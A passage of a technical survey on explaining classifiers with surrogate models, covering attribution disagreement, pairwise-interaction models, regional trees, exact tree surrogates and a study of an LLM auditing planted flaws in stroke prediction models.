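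*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended these comparisons from tables to text. It compared explanations of male and female texts for five language models, using six attribution methods and seven measures of quality. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, and both significant and more than negligible in size in 54.8%. Significant differences appeared in over 80% of runs even when the researchers trained the models from scratch on sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words. This suggests that the explanation methods, and not only biased training data, contribute to the gap.

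These figures are less alarming than they look because the model had to predict gender in those sentence pairs. Differences were rarer in text versions of the COMPAS records, where gender matters less. Two of the seven measures assess concentration, like the complexity and sparseness measures that gave damaged curves better scores in Selbæk and Hammer's test, so a gap in them needn't mean a gap in fidelity. The study also covers attributions for words rather than feature curves. Dhaini and colleagues found only three earlier studies of such disparities, all on tabular data.

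*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats lower explanation quality for some groups as a distinct kind of unfairness, which can come from the model or from the assumptions of the explanation method. It describes a study in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than complex explanations, although the decisions were equally biased. People's impressions therefore cannot replace measuring fidelity for each group, which requires only the group labels and the scores the analyst already has.

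## Why explanations of the same classifier disagree

In the running example, the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.9 has a score of −0.35. The additive surrogate assigns x1 a contribution of +1, the Shapley value of x1 is +0.325, and the slope of the score in x1 is −0.7. All three numbers are correct, but an applicant who received them wouldn't know whether x1 had helped or hurt.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that practitioners consider two explanations to disagree when they have different top features, rank the same features in a different order, or give features opposite signs. It turns these criteria into six measures, which show how much two explanations differ but not why. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that the two explanations have in common. In the case above, the surrogate ranks x1 first and the Shapley values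 rank x2 first, so feature agreement is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

### Eight methods, one kind of fit

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do local function approximation. Each one picks, from a class G of simple functions, the function with the smallest average error on inputs around the case x0:

g* = the g in G that minimizes E[ℓ(F, g, x0, ξ)]

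Here ξ is a random change to the case, drawn from a distribution that defines the neighborhood, and ℓ is the loss. A loss is valid if its average is zero only when g matches F throughout the neighborhood. All eight methods use linear functions for g, but they differ in the neighborhood and in whether g has to match the classifier's scores or its slopes. The table shows their results for the case above.

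| Method | Inputs used | What g has to match | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Immediate surroundings of the case | Slopes | −0.70 | 1.50 |
| SmoothGrad | The case plus normal noise | Slopes | −0.70 | 1.50 |
| C-LIME | The case plus normal noise | Scores | −0.70 | 1.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the case | Slopes | 0.325 | −0.675 |
| Gradient × input | The end of that line, next to the case | Slopes | −0.35 | −1.35 |
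| KernelSHAP | The case with random sets of features at zero | Scores | 0.325 | −0.675 |
| Occlusion | The case with one feature at a time at zero | Scores | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| LIME | As KernelSHAP, with other weights | Scores | Depends on kernel width | Depends on kernel width |

(LIME here is the version that switches features on and off, not the one that samples tables from a normal distribution.)

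The signs for x2 differ only because the first three rows are slopes and the others are contributions measured from zero. Raising x2 raises the score, so its slope is positive, but this case's x2 is below zero, so its contribution is negative. The conflict over x1 is real, because 0.325 (Integrated Gradients) and −0.35 (gradient × input) are both contributions. The slope in x1 falls from 2 to −0.7 along the line from zero to the case. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole line, while gradient × input uses only the slope at the case.

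Han and colleagues found similar groups of methods when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input formed a second group.

### No explanation fits every neighborhood

Han and colleagues use this definition to derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. Each function in G has a largest error over all inputs, and d(F, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. If an explanation's error stays below some small ε throughout one neighborhood, there is always another neighborhood in which its error reaches at least d(F, G). This is because every function in G has an error of at least d(F, G) at some input, and we can place a neighborhood around that input.

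In the running example with absolute error, d(F, G) is 3 in log-odds. The interaction 3·x1·x2 equals 3 at two corners of the square and −3 at the other two, and neither a linear function nor feature curves can get closer than 3 at all four corners. The tangent at the case is accurate to within 0.03 if neither feature moves by more than 0.1 from the case, but it is off by 8.55 at the corner x1 = −1, x2 = 1.

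The theorem amounts to little more than the fact that a flat surface can't match a bent one everywhere, and the neighborhood where an explanation fits poorly may be one that nobody asked about. In practice, "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies a neighborhood. When Han and colleagues tested explanations by setting features to zero, the methods that compare the case with zero did best, and when they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Any ranking of methods by fidelity therefore depends partly on the inputs used for the test.

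To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose a check called model recovery, which requires that if the black box is linear, the explanation return its weights. The first three methods in the table do this for continuous features. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For features that are only on or off, they recommend the methods that switch features off, and for features with several discrete values they find none of the eight suitable. But the check assumes that the user wants a slope. Someone who wants to know how much income contributed to a score would be right to prefer the weight times the income.

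### Equally accurate classifiers with different boundaries

Even with a fixed explanation method, the explanation depends on which classifier the developer trained. When data have many features, most combinations of feature values have no examples, and models that fit the data equally well can behave differently on those combinations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares a linear regression and a random forest trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The models had accuracies of 71% and 74% and gave the same label in 94% of cases, but their SHAP attributions differed, even for a patient to whom both gave the same label.

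The differences extend to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the case that would have switched the label. On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

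In the running example, suppose a second classifier has the score 1.65·x1 + 3·x1·x2. Its horizontal boundary lies at x2 = −0.55 instead of the first classifier's −2/3, so the two agree on 94% of inputs and their accuracies can't differ by more than six percentage points. Both label the earlier case negative. But the Shapley value of x1 is 0.325 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second, and raising x2 by 0.25 changes only the first classifier's label.

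Different functions should have different explanations, so these differences are not errors. They still matter to anyone who takes an explanation as a fact about the world, because an equally good model could have a different explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes this precise for rankings of closely correlated features. If two equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, a ranking that follows each model changes from one to the other, a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them, and a ranking that leaves the features tied is incomplete. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Someone explaining a single fixed classifier loses little by giving up stability.

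Bordt and colleagues also found explanations that looked alike when they should have differed. On the breast cancer data, the SHAP plots of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. However, the plots rescale every explanation to the same total size. A model trained on random labels would probably have much smaller attributions, and the rescaling would hide the difference.

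### Uncertainty from the shape of the nearby boundary

Repeating LIME with new random samples shows how much its explanation varies by chance, but not whether the classifier itself changes abruptly near the case being explained. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same prediction. The most important feature is different for each patient because the decision boundary near them is wavy.

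Hill and colleagues' method, GPEC, samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary. On a straight boundary this equals the ordinary distance, and every bend makes it longer. In the running example, the points (0.5, −0.67) and (0, −0.9) are 0.55 apart in a straight line and 0.73 apart along the boundary. GPEC converts these distances into a similarity between cases, giving most weight to the boundary points closest to each case. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this similarity. A Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts the explanation of a new case from those of similar cases. The uncertainty is high when few explained cases are similar to the new one, and sampling error in the explanations, such as LIME's, increases it further.

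GPEC computes uncertainty from the positions of the explained cases and the sampling error of their explanations, but not from the attributions. With the same settings, the gradient and exact Shapley values therefore get identical uncertainty, although they disagree about the sign of x1's attribution. The uncertainty can indicate that a neighbor's explanation may not apply, but not which method to believe.

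### Several explanations that fit the same answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to a lack of identifiability, in the statistical sense. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate for a task, which consists of a distribution of queries, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error. If several tie for the lowest, all of them should be reported.

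When x2 always equals x1 in the running example, several pairs of feature curves reproduce every score, so the task is not identifiable. If x2 is instead independent of x1 in half of the queries, there is a single best pair, but it leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. The analyst has to choose between these situations by deciding which inputs matter.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not always break a tie between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone explains the output equally well and equally simply. Changing one node at a time resolves the tie, because only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts all the results.

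### What a single attribution can't settle

A feature's attribution for one case may not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, no rule for inferring this from the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Any such rule's worst-case success rates on models where the score rises and on models where it falls add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

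The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions have local accuracy, and linear if each feature's attribution in an additive model depends only on that feature's own curve. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around the case and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighborhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the case with linear pieces elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can.

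The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the baseline data as well as the neighborhood. In an additive model, the curve 2·x1 has height 1 at x1 = 0.5 and an overall average of 0, so the attribution there is 1. A second curve that equals 2 − 2·x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and averages −1/9 elsewhere has the same height at 0.5 and the same overall average. Its attribution is therefore also 1, even though it falls at 0.5 while the first curve rises.

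The theorem doesn't cover linear models or gradients, and gradients correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes. It is also a worst-case result about one attribution for one case. Plotting the attributions of many cases against the feature does show where an additive classifier's curve rises. For one family of very simple models, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time, which is poor but better than chance.

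They also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Part of the failure comes from the test's assumption that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output. With the curve 2·x1, the attribution at x1 = −0.5 is −1, yet raising x1 still raises the score, so the assumption fails in about half of all cases even when the model is linear. This would also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when its baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value can then be below the baseline.

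*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients are uninformative if the classifier could be any polynomial, because some polynomial matches the score and slopes at the case being explained and gives any chosen labels to any finite set of other points. Gradients become informative if the slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly. Suppose the applicant in the running example knows that no slope changes by more than 3 per unit. Raising x2 by t then adds at least 1.5·t − 1.5·t² to the score, so a rise of just over 0.371 is certain to switch the label, though the rise actually needed is 0.233.

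### Choosing the question before the method

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the classifier directly. In the running example, a single extra query at a higher x1 shows that raising it doesn't help. They also give a guarantee for finding out whether a feature matters at all near a case. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

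1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries succeed 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, the calculated requirement is about 20,000 queries for a success rate over 90%, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries are therefore best for narrow questions, but a summary such as a set of curves is still useful for deciding which questions to ask.

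The output scale needs to be fixed too. For the same case, the Shapley value of x1 is 0.325 on log-odds, about 0.06 on probabilities and −0.17 on labels coded +1 and −1. The sign changes even though the classifier, method and data are the same. Much of the ambiguity disappears once the question, the neighborhood, the reference data and the output scale are settled, although Bordt and colleagues are right that, in general, there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible explanation over another. These choices need to be settled before the explanation is computed, because whoever controls the model or the method can steer the result.

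*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a test against random baselines. The analyst chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between attributions and actual changes in the score. They then apply the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

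With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. In one experiment, simple classifiers trained on the internal values of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance at every layer. However, they did not do significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers trained on the internal values of 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT.

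This test suits claims about what a network has learned better than it suits feature curves, because curves can describe an untrained network accurately too. It also needs comparable models, which someone with only query access has to approximate by training substitutes. In that case, the shuffled curves that Selbæk and Hammer used are a better control, since they require nothing but the classifier's scores.

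## Adding feature pairs, regions or many more terms

No set of one-feature curves can explain more than 57% of the variance in the running example's scores. A surrogate can do better by including terms for pairs of features, using different curves in different parts of the input space, or adding terms until it reproduces every decision, but each of these gives the reader more to study.

### Heat maps for pairs of features

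A generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, adds a few functions of two features to the usual curves:

F̂(x) = h0 + Σ hj(xj) + Σ hjk(xj, xk)

Analysts usually draw each surface hjk as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and color showing the contribution to the score. In the running example, the curve 2·x1 and the surface 3·x1·x2 make the surrogate exact.

Ten features form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so the analyst has to choose which pairs to include. The usual procedure first fits the one-feature curves and computes the residuals. It then runs a quick test on each pair, making one cut on each feature to sort the inputs into four groups and predicting the average residual in each group. The test tries many cut positions and keeps the best. The procedure ranks the pairs by how much of the residual variance this crude model removes. Explainable boosting machines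 use this heuristic, known as FAST.

In the running example, the residual is 3·x1·x2, which has variance 1. Cutting both features at zero gives four groups with average residuals of 0.75 or −0.75, which removes 56% of the variance. The four averages would make a poor final model, but they are enough to distinguish this pair from one with no interaction.

For each of the top pairs, the procedure then fits a surface to the residuals, using small trees that can split on either feature. The ranking is less reliable when features are dependent. If a third feature closely follows x2, pairing it with x1 removes nearly as much variance as pairing x1 with x2, and the reader may get a heat map for a feature that the classifier never uses.

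### Separating the curves from the surfaces

The same score can be divided between curves and surfaces in many ways. The score of the running example also equals

−x1 − 3·x2 + 3·(x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 3.

A surrogate in this form is exact, but its plots show falling lines for both features and a heat map with no negative values. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that raising x1 lowers the score, although doing so increases it in five cases out of six.

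A procedure called purification removes this ambiguity by moving out of the surface, and into the curves, everything a single-feature curve can represent. At each value of x1, the surface averages 3·x1 + 3 over x2. Moving this average into the curve for x1 changes its slope from −1 to 2 and leaves the surface 3·(x1 + 1)·x2. At each value of x2, the remaining surface averages 3·x2 over x1, and moving that into the curve for x2 makes the curve flat. The surface is now 3·x1·x2, and the constants cancel.

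One pass is enough when the features are independent. Otherwise the averages have to be weighted by the data distribution, and correcting them along one axis can change them along the other, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. The result is Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA, in which the curves can still include part of an interaction.

Even after purification, the reader has to combine plots to see what a feature does. At x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.9, the curve for x1 contributes 1 and the heat map contributes −1.35. Raising x1 to 1 changes these to 2 and −2.7, so the total falls from −0.35 to −0.70. Finding this takes four readings, two of them from colors. In a surrogate with ten features and 15 pairs, each feature appears in three heat maps on average, and the reader has to check all of them.

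Adding feature pairs can improve fidelity enough to justify the extra complexity. On Tan and colleagues' Bikeshare data, pairs closed about three fifths of the gap in error between the curves and the network. Interactions among three features are still left out, because no simple plot can show them.

### A separate set of curves for each region

A surrogate can also use different one-feature curves in different regions. In the running example, splitting the inputs at x2 = −2/3 gives x1 a slope of 2.5 above the split and −0.5 below it. Together, the two lines raise R² from 4/7 to 3/4 and label agreement from 83% to 100%.

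A model-based tree finds such regions automatically. An ordinary regression tree predicts a constant in each leaf, while a model-based tree fits a small model there, such as a weighted sum of the features. It works as follows:

1. Fit the small model to all the cases in the current node, with the classifier's scores as the outcome.
2. Look for the split that most improves the fit.
3. Divide the cases and repeat in both parts until a stopping rule applies.

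Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compare four algorithms that differ mainly in how they choose splits. SLIM tries every split on every feature and fits a model on each side, which tends to favor features with many possible split points. MOB, CTree and GUIDE first use a statistical test to pick the feature, then look for the split point. MOB, for example, tests whether the small model's coefficients vary with a feature.

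In one simulation the true score was x1 + 4·x2 + 3·x2·x3, whose interaction is as smooth as the one in the running example. The researchers trained each surrogate on 1,000 predictions from a linear model that included the interaction, and repeated this 100 times. Trees with about two leaves reached an R² of 0.963 on new cases, and trees with about 16 leaves reached 0.999. A surrogate without any split would have reached about 0.85. The number of leaves in SLIM's trees was sensitive to the stopping rule, and at the middle of three settings it ranged from 5 to 16 between repetitions.

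In another simulation, the slope of one feature depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether a third feature was above its average, so four regions describe the score completely. SLIM and GUIDE found these regions, while MOB and CTree split on the wrong feature and fit worse despite using many more leaves. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups. For smooth interactions they prefer MOB and CTree, which gave more stable trees. They also advise comparing these trees with a GA2M, since approximating a smooth interaction takes many splits.

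### Splitting where the ICE lines disagree

Model-based trees with linear leaves have a further weakness. They also split where a single feature has a curved effect, even if it interacts with nothing. GADGET, the method introduced in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, avoids this by choosing splits from the ICE lines. The analyst first names the features whose curves matter and the features on which the method may split. GADGET then takes these steps:

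1. For each feature of interest, compute every case's ICE line and shift it to average zero.
2. For a candidate split, divide the cases into two groups. At each grid value, take the squared distance between each line and its group's average line.
3. Add up these distances over all lines, grid values, features of interest and both groups.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total, then repeat within each group.

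Since the shifted lines differ only where the feature has interactions, a curved effect alone can't cause a split. The same steps work with accumulated local effects or SHAP values in place of ICE lines. REPID, an earlier method, is the special case that uses ICE lines and one feature. Because it runs separately for each feature, it typically produces different regions for each, which makes the plots hard to read together. The Python package Effector implements regional versions of partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP dependence plots.

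The table shows the criterion for the running example, with x1 as the feature of interest and splits allowed on x2. The spread is the average squared distance between the lines and their group's average.

| Regions of x2 | Slopes of x1 | Spread of the lines | R² | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 83% |
| Two, split at −2/3 | −0.5 and 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Two, split at 0 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 83% |
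| Four of equal width | −0.25, 1.25, 2.75 and 4.25 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Sixteen of equal width | From −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 98% |

GADGET would split at x2 = 0, since that gives the smallest spread. Both regions would then have rising lines, and the surrogate would still mislabel every case in the strip below x2 = −2/3. Splitting at x2 = −2/3 would correct all the labels, but it leaves a much larger spread. An analyst who wants to explain decisions can run the same search on labels coded +1 and −1, which selects x2 = −2/3 because the spread there falls to zero.

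The choice of features of interest also matters. If x1 and x2 are both of interest and both can be used for splitting, the splits at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 tie exactly. Splitting on x2 gives two slopes for x1 and a flat line for x2. Splitting on x1 gives one slope for x1 and two opposite slopes for x2. Chance differences between samples would decide which explanation the reader gets.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* proves that the spread reaches zero after enough splits if the method may split on every feature involved in the interactions. For a smooth interaction, this happens only when each region contains a single value of x2, and the result is then no longer a summary. Sixteen lines for x1 also show less than one heat map does.

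Regions work best when the interacting feature has few values. In the bicycle rental data, the effect of the hour of day differs between working days and other days, so two curves show the whole interaction. In a simulation similar to one by Goldstein and colleagues, the effect of x1 reversed with the sign of x3, and a single split near x3 = 0 removed almost all the spread.

### Rules and explanation maps

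Some regional surrogates use rules instead of curves. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes MUSE, which produces if-then rules on two levels. The outer rules define regions, and the inner rules give the classifier's label within each region. For the running example, two outer rules on x2, each with two inner rules on x1, would reproduce every label but not the scores.

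MUSE builds its rules from combinations of conditions that are common in the data. It rewards label agreement and coverage, and penalizes long or overlapping rules. In the experiments, the researchers allowed at most 20 rules and five regions. A user can also choose the features that define the regions. For instance, a doctor interested in smoking and exercise gets rules for each combination of the two.

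On records of depression diagnoses, MUSE matched about 80% of a five-layer network's labels with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the competing methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Even so, a rule with ten conditions is hard to keep in mind.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) groups inputs by the features that matter at the nearest part of the decision boundary. The algorithm starts with a box around all the inputs of interest. At each corner, it finds the nearest boundary point and fits a linear model there. If the weights at the corners differ by more than a set tolerance, it halves the box and repeats. Afterwards, it merges similar boxes and averages their weights.

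In the running example, only x1 matters at the corner (1, 1), where the nearest line is x1 = 0, and only x2 matters at (1, −1), where the nearest line is x2 = −2/3. The feature that matters changes across two diagonals through the point where the lines cross, and boxes can follow a diagonal only in steps.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared their maps with summaries built from LIME and SHAP on two medical data sets. Label agreement was 0.86 and 0.88 for the maps and between 0.49 and 0.62 for the summaries, but by their count the maps contain about five times as many numbers. They measured agreement on points spread evenly through the region of interest, which would include inputs unlike the real data. With a fixed tolerance on the heart disease data, the maps' agreement ranged from 0.97 for a logistic regression to 0.56 for a support vector machine, the classifier that most needed explaining.

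### Tests with readers

Lakkaraju and colleagues showed each of 33 people one of three kinds of rules explaining the depression network and asked them five questions, such as whether they could be sure that a 65-year-old woman would get the label "healthy".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
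| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the groups were equal in size, MUSE and the decision sets differ by about three answers out of 55. The time differences are more convincing. Eleven other people saw rules organized around the features in each question and answered 98.3% correctly in half the time. However, the answer key came from the explanation, so the study shows that people could follow the rules, not that they could predict the network.

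Chowdhury and colleagues asked ten students with some background in machine learning to predict the classifier's own label, using both an explanation map and a set of MUSE rules. The students predicted labels 8.5% better with MUSE, but did 46% better with the maps when naming the main features in a region. The study design partly favored the maps on the second task, because the correct answers came from LIME, which the maps approximate. Seven of the ten students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand.

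Neither study tested heat maps or regional curves, so neither shows how many of these a reader can use. Until someone measures that, an analyst should add a heat map only when it clearly improves fidelity, and should report the improvement.

### One tree identical to a whole forest

A single decision tree can be an exact surrogate for a tree ensemble. The ensemble's trees split the features at fixed thresholds, which together cut the input space into boxes. All inputs in a box get the same label, so one sufficiently large tree can reproduce the ensemble's decisions everywhere. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) finds the smallest such tree.

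Their algorithm builds the smallest tree for a region from the smallest trees for its parts. If every box in a region has the same label, the tree is a single leaf. Otherwise the algorithm compares possible splits, using stored results for the smaller regions on either side. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the computing time grew exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm also needs access to the classifier's own trees, so query access is not enough.

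The researchers tested it on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, after sorting continuous features into ten levels. The table shows the average number of leaves. Pruning starts from the exact trees of minimum depth.

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, minimum depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
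| FICO | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

An exact tree can be smaller than the forest, as with HTRU2, but for breast cancer even the smallest exact tree has 890 leaves, which is too many to read. These forests have far fewer trees than the hundreds common in practice. *PACE* (2026) also notes that an exact single tree may remain very large.

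Vidal and colleagues pruned the exact trees by removing every split that had no training cases on one side, such as a split that separates pregnant men from other men. For the breast cancer data, this removed 98% of the leaves, so most of the exact tree described how the forest treats inputs in regions with no training cases.

Pruning also ends the guarantee. Vidal and colleagues report that average accuracy hardly changed, from 0.804 to 0.803, but accuracy is the wrong test for an explanation. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 0.746 to 0.750, so the pruned tree must have labelled some patients differently from the forest. It would be more useful to know how often the two agree on new cases.

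A faster version of the algorithm keeps the guarantee but does not search for the smallest tree. It samples 1,000 boxes to choose each split and then proves that every leaf has a single label. The resulting trees had about 20% more leaves on average, and the algorithm took less than a minute on data with 50 features.

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest so that every decision stays the same. Finding the smallest such ensemble is also NP-hard, and the reader still has to interpret several trees voting together. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes a much cruder option, showing only the tree that is on average most similar to the others in the forest. That tree is easy to read but can contain splits on irrelevant features at any depth, which a reader could mistake for the forest's logic.

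As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring identical decisions only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. This seems the most useful kind of exactness for auditing how a classifier treats real people, provided the auditor says which inputs were left out.

A surrogate can also be exact and short if it covers only some of the inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe "interpretable companions", rule lists that approximate a black box on part of its domain and leave the rest to the black box. In the running example, the rule that the label is positive when x1 is positive is correct for every input with x2 above −2/3, which is five sixths of the inputs. Readers can tell from this condition that the rule does not apply to the rejected applicant at x2 = −0.9.

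## What audits with surrogate models find, and when to use a readable model instead

A surrogate can reproduce most of a classifier's scores without revealing a serious fault. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant faults in working models and check whether an auditor finds them.

### Planted flaws in stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test on public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients between 1991 and 1996. The inputs were 25 clinical variables, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The models predicted either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression with curved terms, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.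 They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, adding one flaw to each copy's log-odds. The flaws were of three kinds:

- The model's log-odds were too low by 1 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, such as women with a certain loss of vision.
- An established risk factor, such as age, had the opposite effect.
- The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

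The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could send made-up patients to a model and read the log-odds it returned, but couldn't see the model's internals or any real outcomes. It audited each of the 32 models three times. Each audit had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the runs, and a program applied them.

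GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds for later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a 42-term surrogate fitted by an analyst. Some of that advantage probably comes from length, since Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang accept that a clinician couldn't read one at a glance.

| Kind of model | AUC for predicting death (clean model) | R² of GPT-6 Astra's surrogate | R² of the analyst's surrogate | Problems reported per audit |
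|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to finding the flaw in 23 of 24 models. It missed the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression where having a visuospatial disorder lowered the predicted risk of death.

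A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the audit found all 24 flaws. It searched for subgroups whose scores departed from an additive fit, checked the average effect of each established risk factor, and looked for the largest jump in each continuous feature's partial dependence curve. Simple methods can therefore find large flaws of a known kind. But Liu and Yang knew which three kinds to look for and gave the script the list of risk factors. Even so, an earlier version found no planted subgroups in a trial run, and they had to change how it searched. GPT-6 Astra had no list of risk factors, but its prompt also named the three kinds of problem. The study doesn't show what either auditor would find without being told what to look for.

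A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a serious flaw. In the running example, suppose someone subtracts 1 from the score whenever x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, which affects one input in 16. A surrogate with the original formula, 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2, misses this flaw completely and still has an R² of 0.97. The feature curves show it only partly. Each curve drops by 0.25 at 0.5, because only a quarter of the inputs above either cut-off belong to the subgroup. Together the two drops account for half of the planted shift, and they also lower the estimated score of inputs that exceed only one cut-off. The drops appear as small steps in separate plots, with no sign that they come from one group. To find the group, the auditor has to test pairs of features or split the data.

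### Reports of problems that were not there

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance, which mostly required an average departure of at least 0.25 in log-odds. They had expected at most 10% to fail. When they examined the failed reports afterwards, most described real but smaller effects, and others held only for some patients. They could not find the effects described in the remaining 164 (15% of the checkable reports) in the model.

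Four in five reports were about steps in a model's score, and most came from the two kinds of model whose scores change only in steps. Reports of small steps in boosted tree models are usually correct but rarely useful.

The results on the eight clean models are more worrying. Audits listed an average of 17.3 problems for a clean model and 10.0 for a flawed one, and 21 of the 24 audits of clean models listed at least one. Liu and Yang note in the auditor's favor that it almost always put the planted flaw first, but this doesn't help a reader tell whether a model is flawed, because lists for clean models also have a first item. In 11 of the 24 audits of clean models, the first problem listed was not in the model, and in only 6 did it pass the check.

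Suppose one model in ten has a flaw as large as the planted ones. In 100 audits, GPT-6 Astra would find about ten flaws and report problems in about 79 of the 90 other models. Checking the first item on each list with further queries would cut the 79 to about 23. Those 23 would be real irregularities, and a person would have to decide whether they matter. The check needs no patient outcomes, so Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program verify them before anyone reads the list.

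The unexpected relationships the auditor reported were even less reliable. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who joined the trial later, using a regression that adjusted for all 25 inputs. They compared the results with those of a regression scan, which searches the training data directly for the strongest relationships without a black box or a language model.

| Source of the relationships | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed a check on the training data | Of those, held in later patients |
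|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 103 | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 82 | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 79 | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 17 | 12% |

The 28% makes the scan look better than it is, because its list is shorter and contains only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two sources are about equal. Of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that held up, the scan had also found 16. An accurate description of a flexible model includes the noise the model has learned, so an auditor who wants to learn about patients needs to go back to the data.

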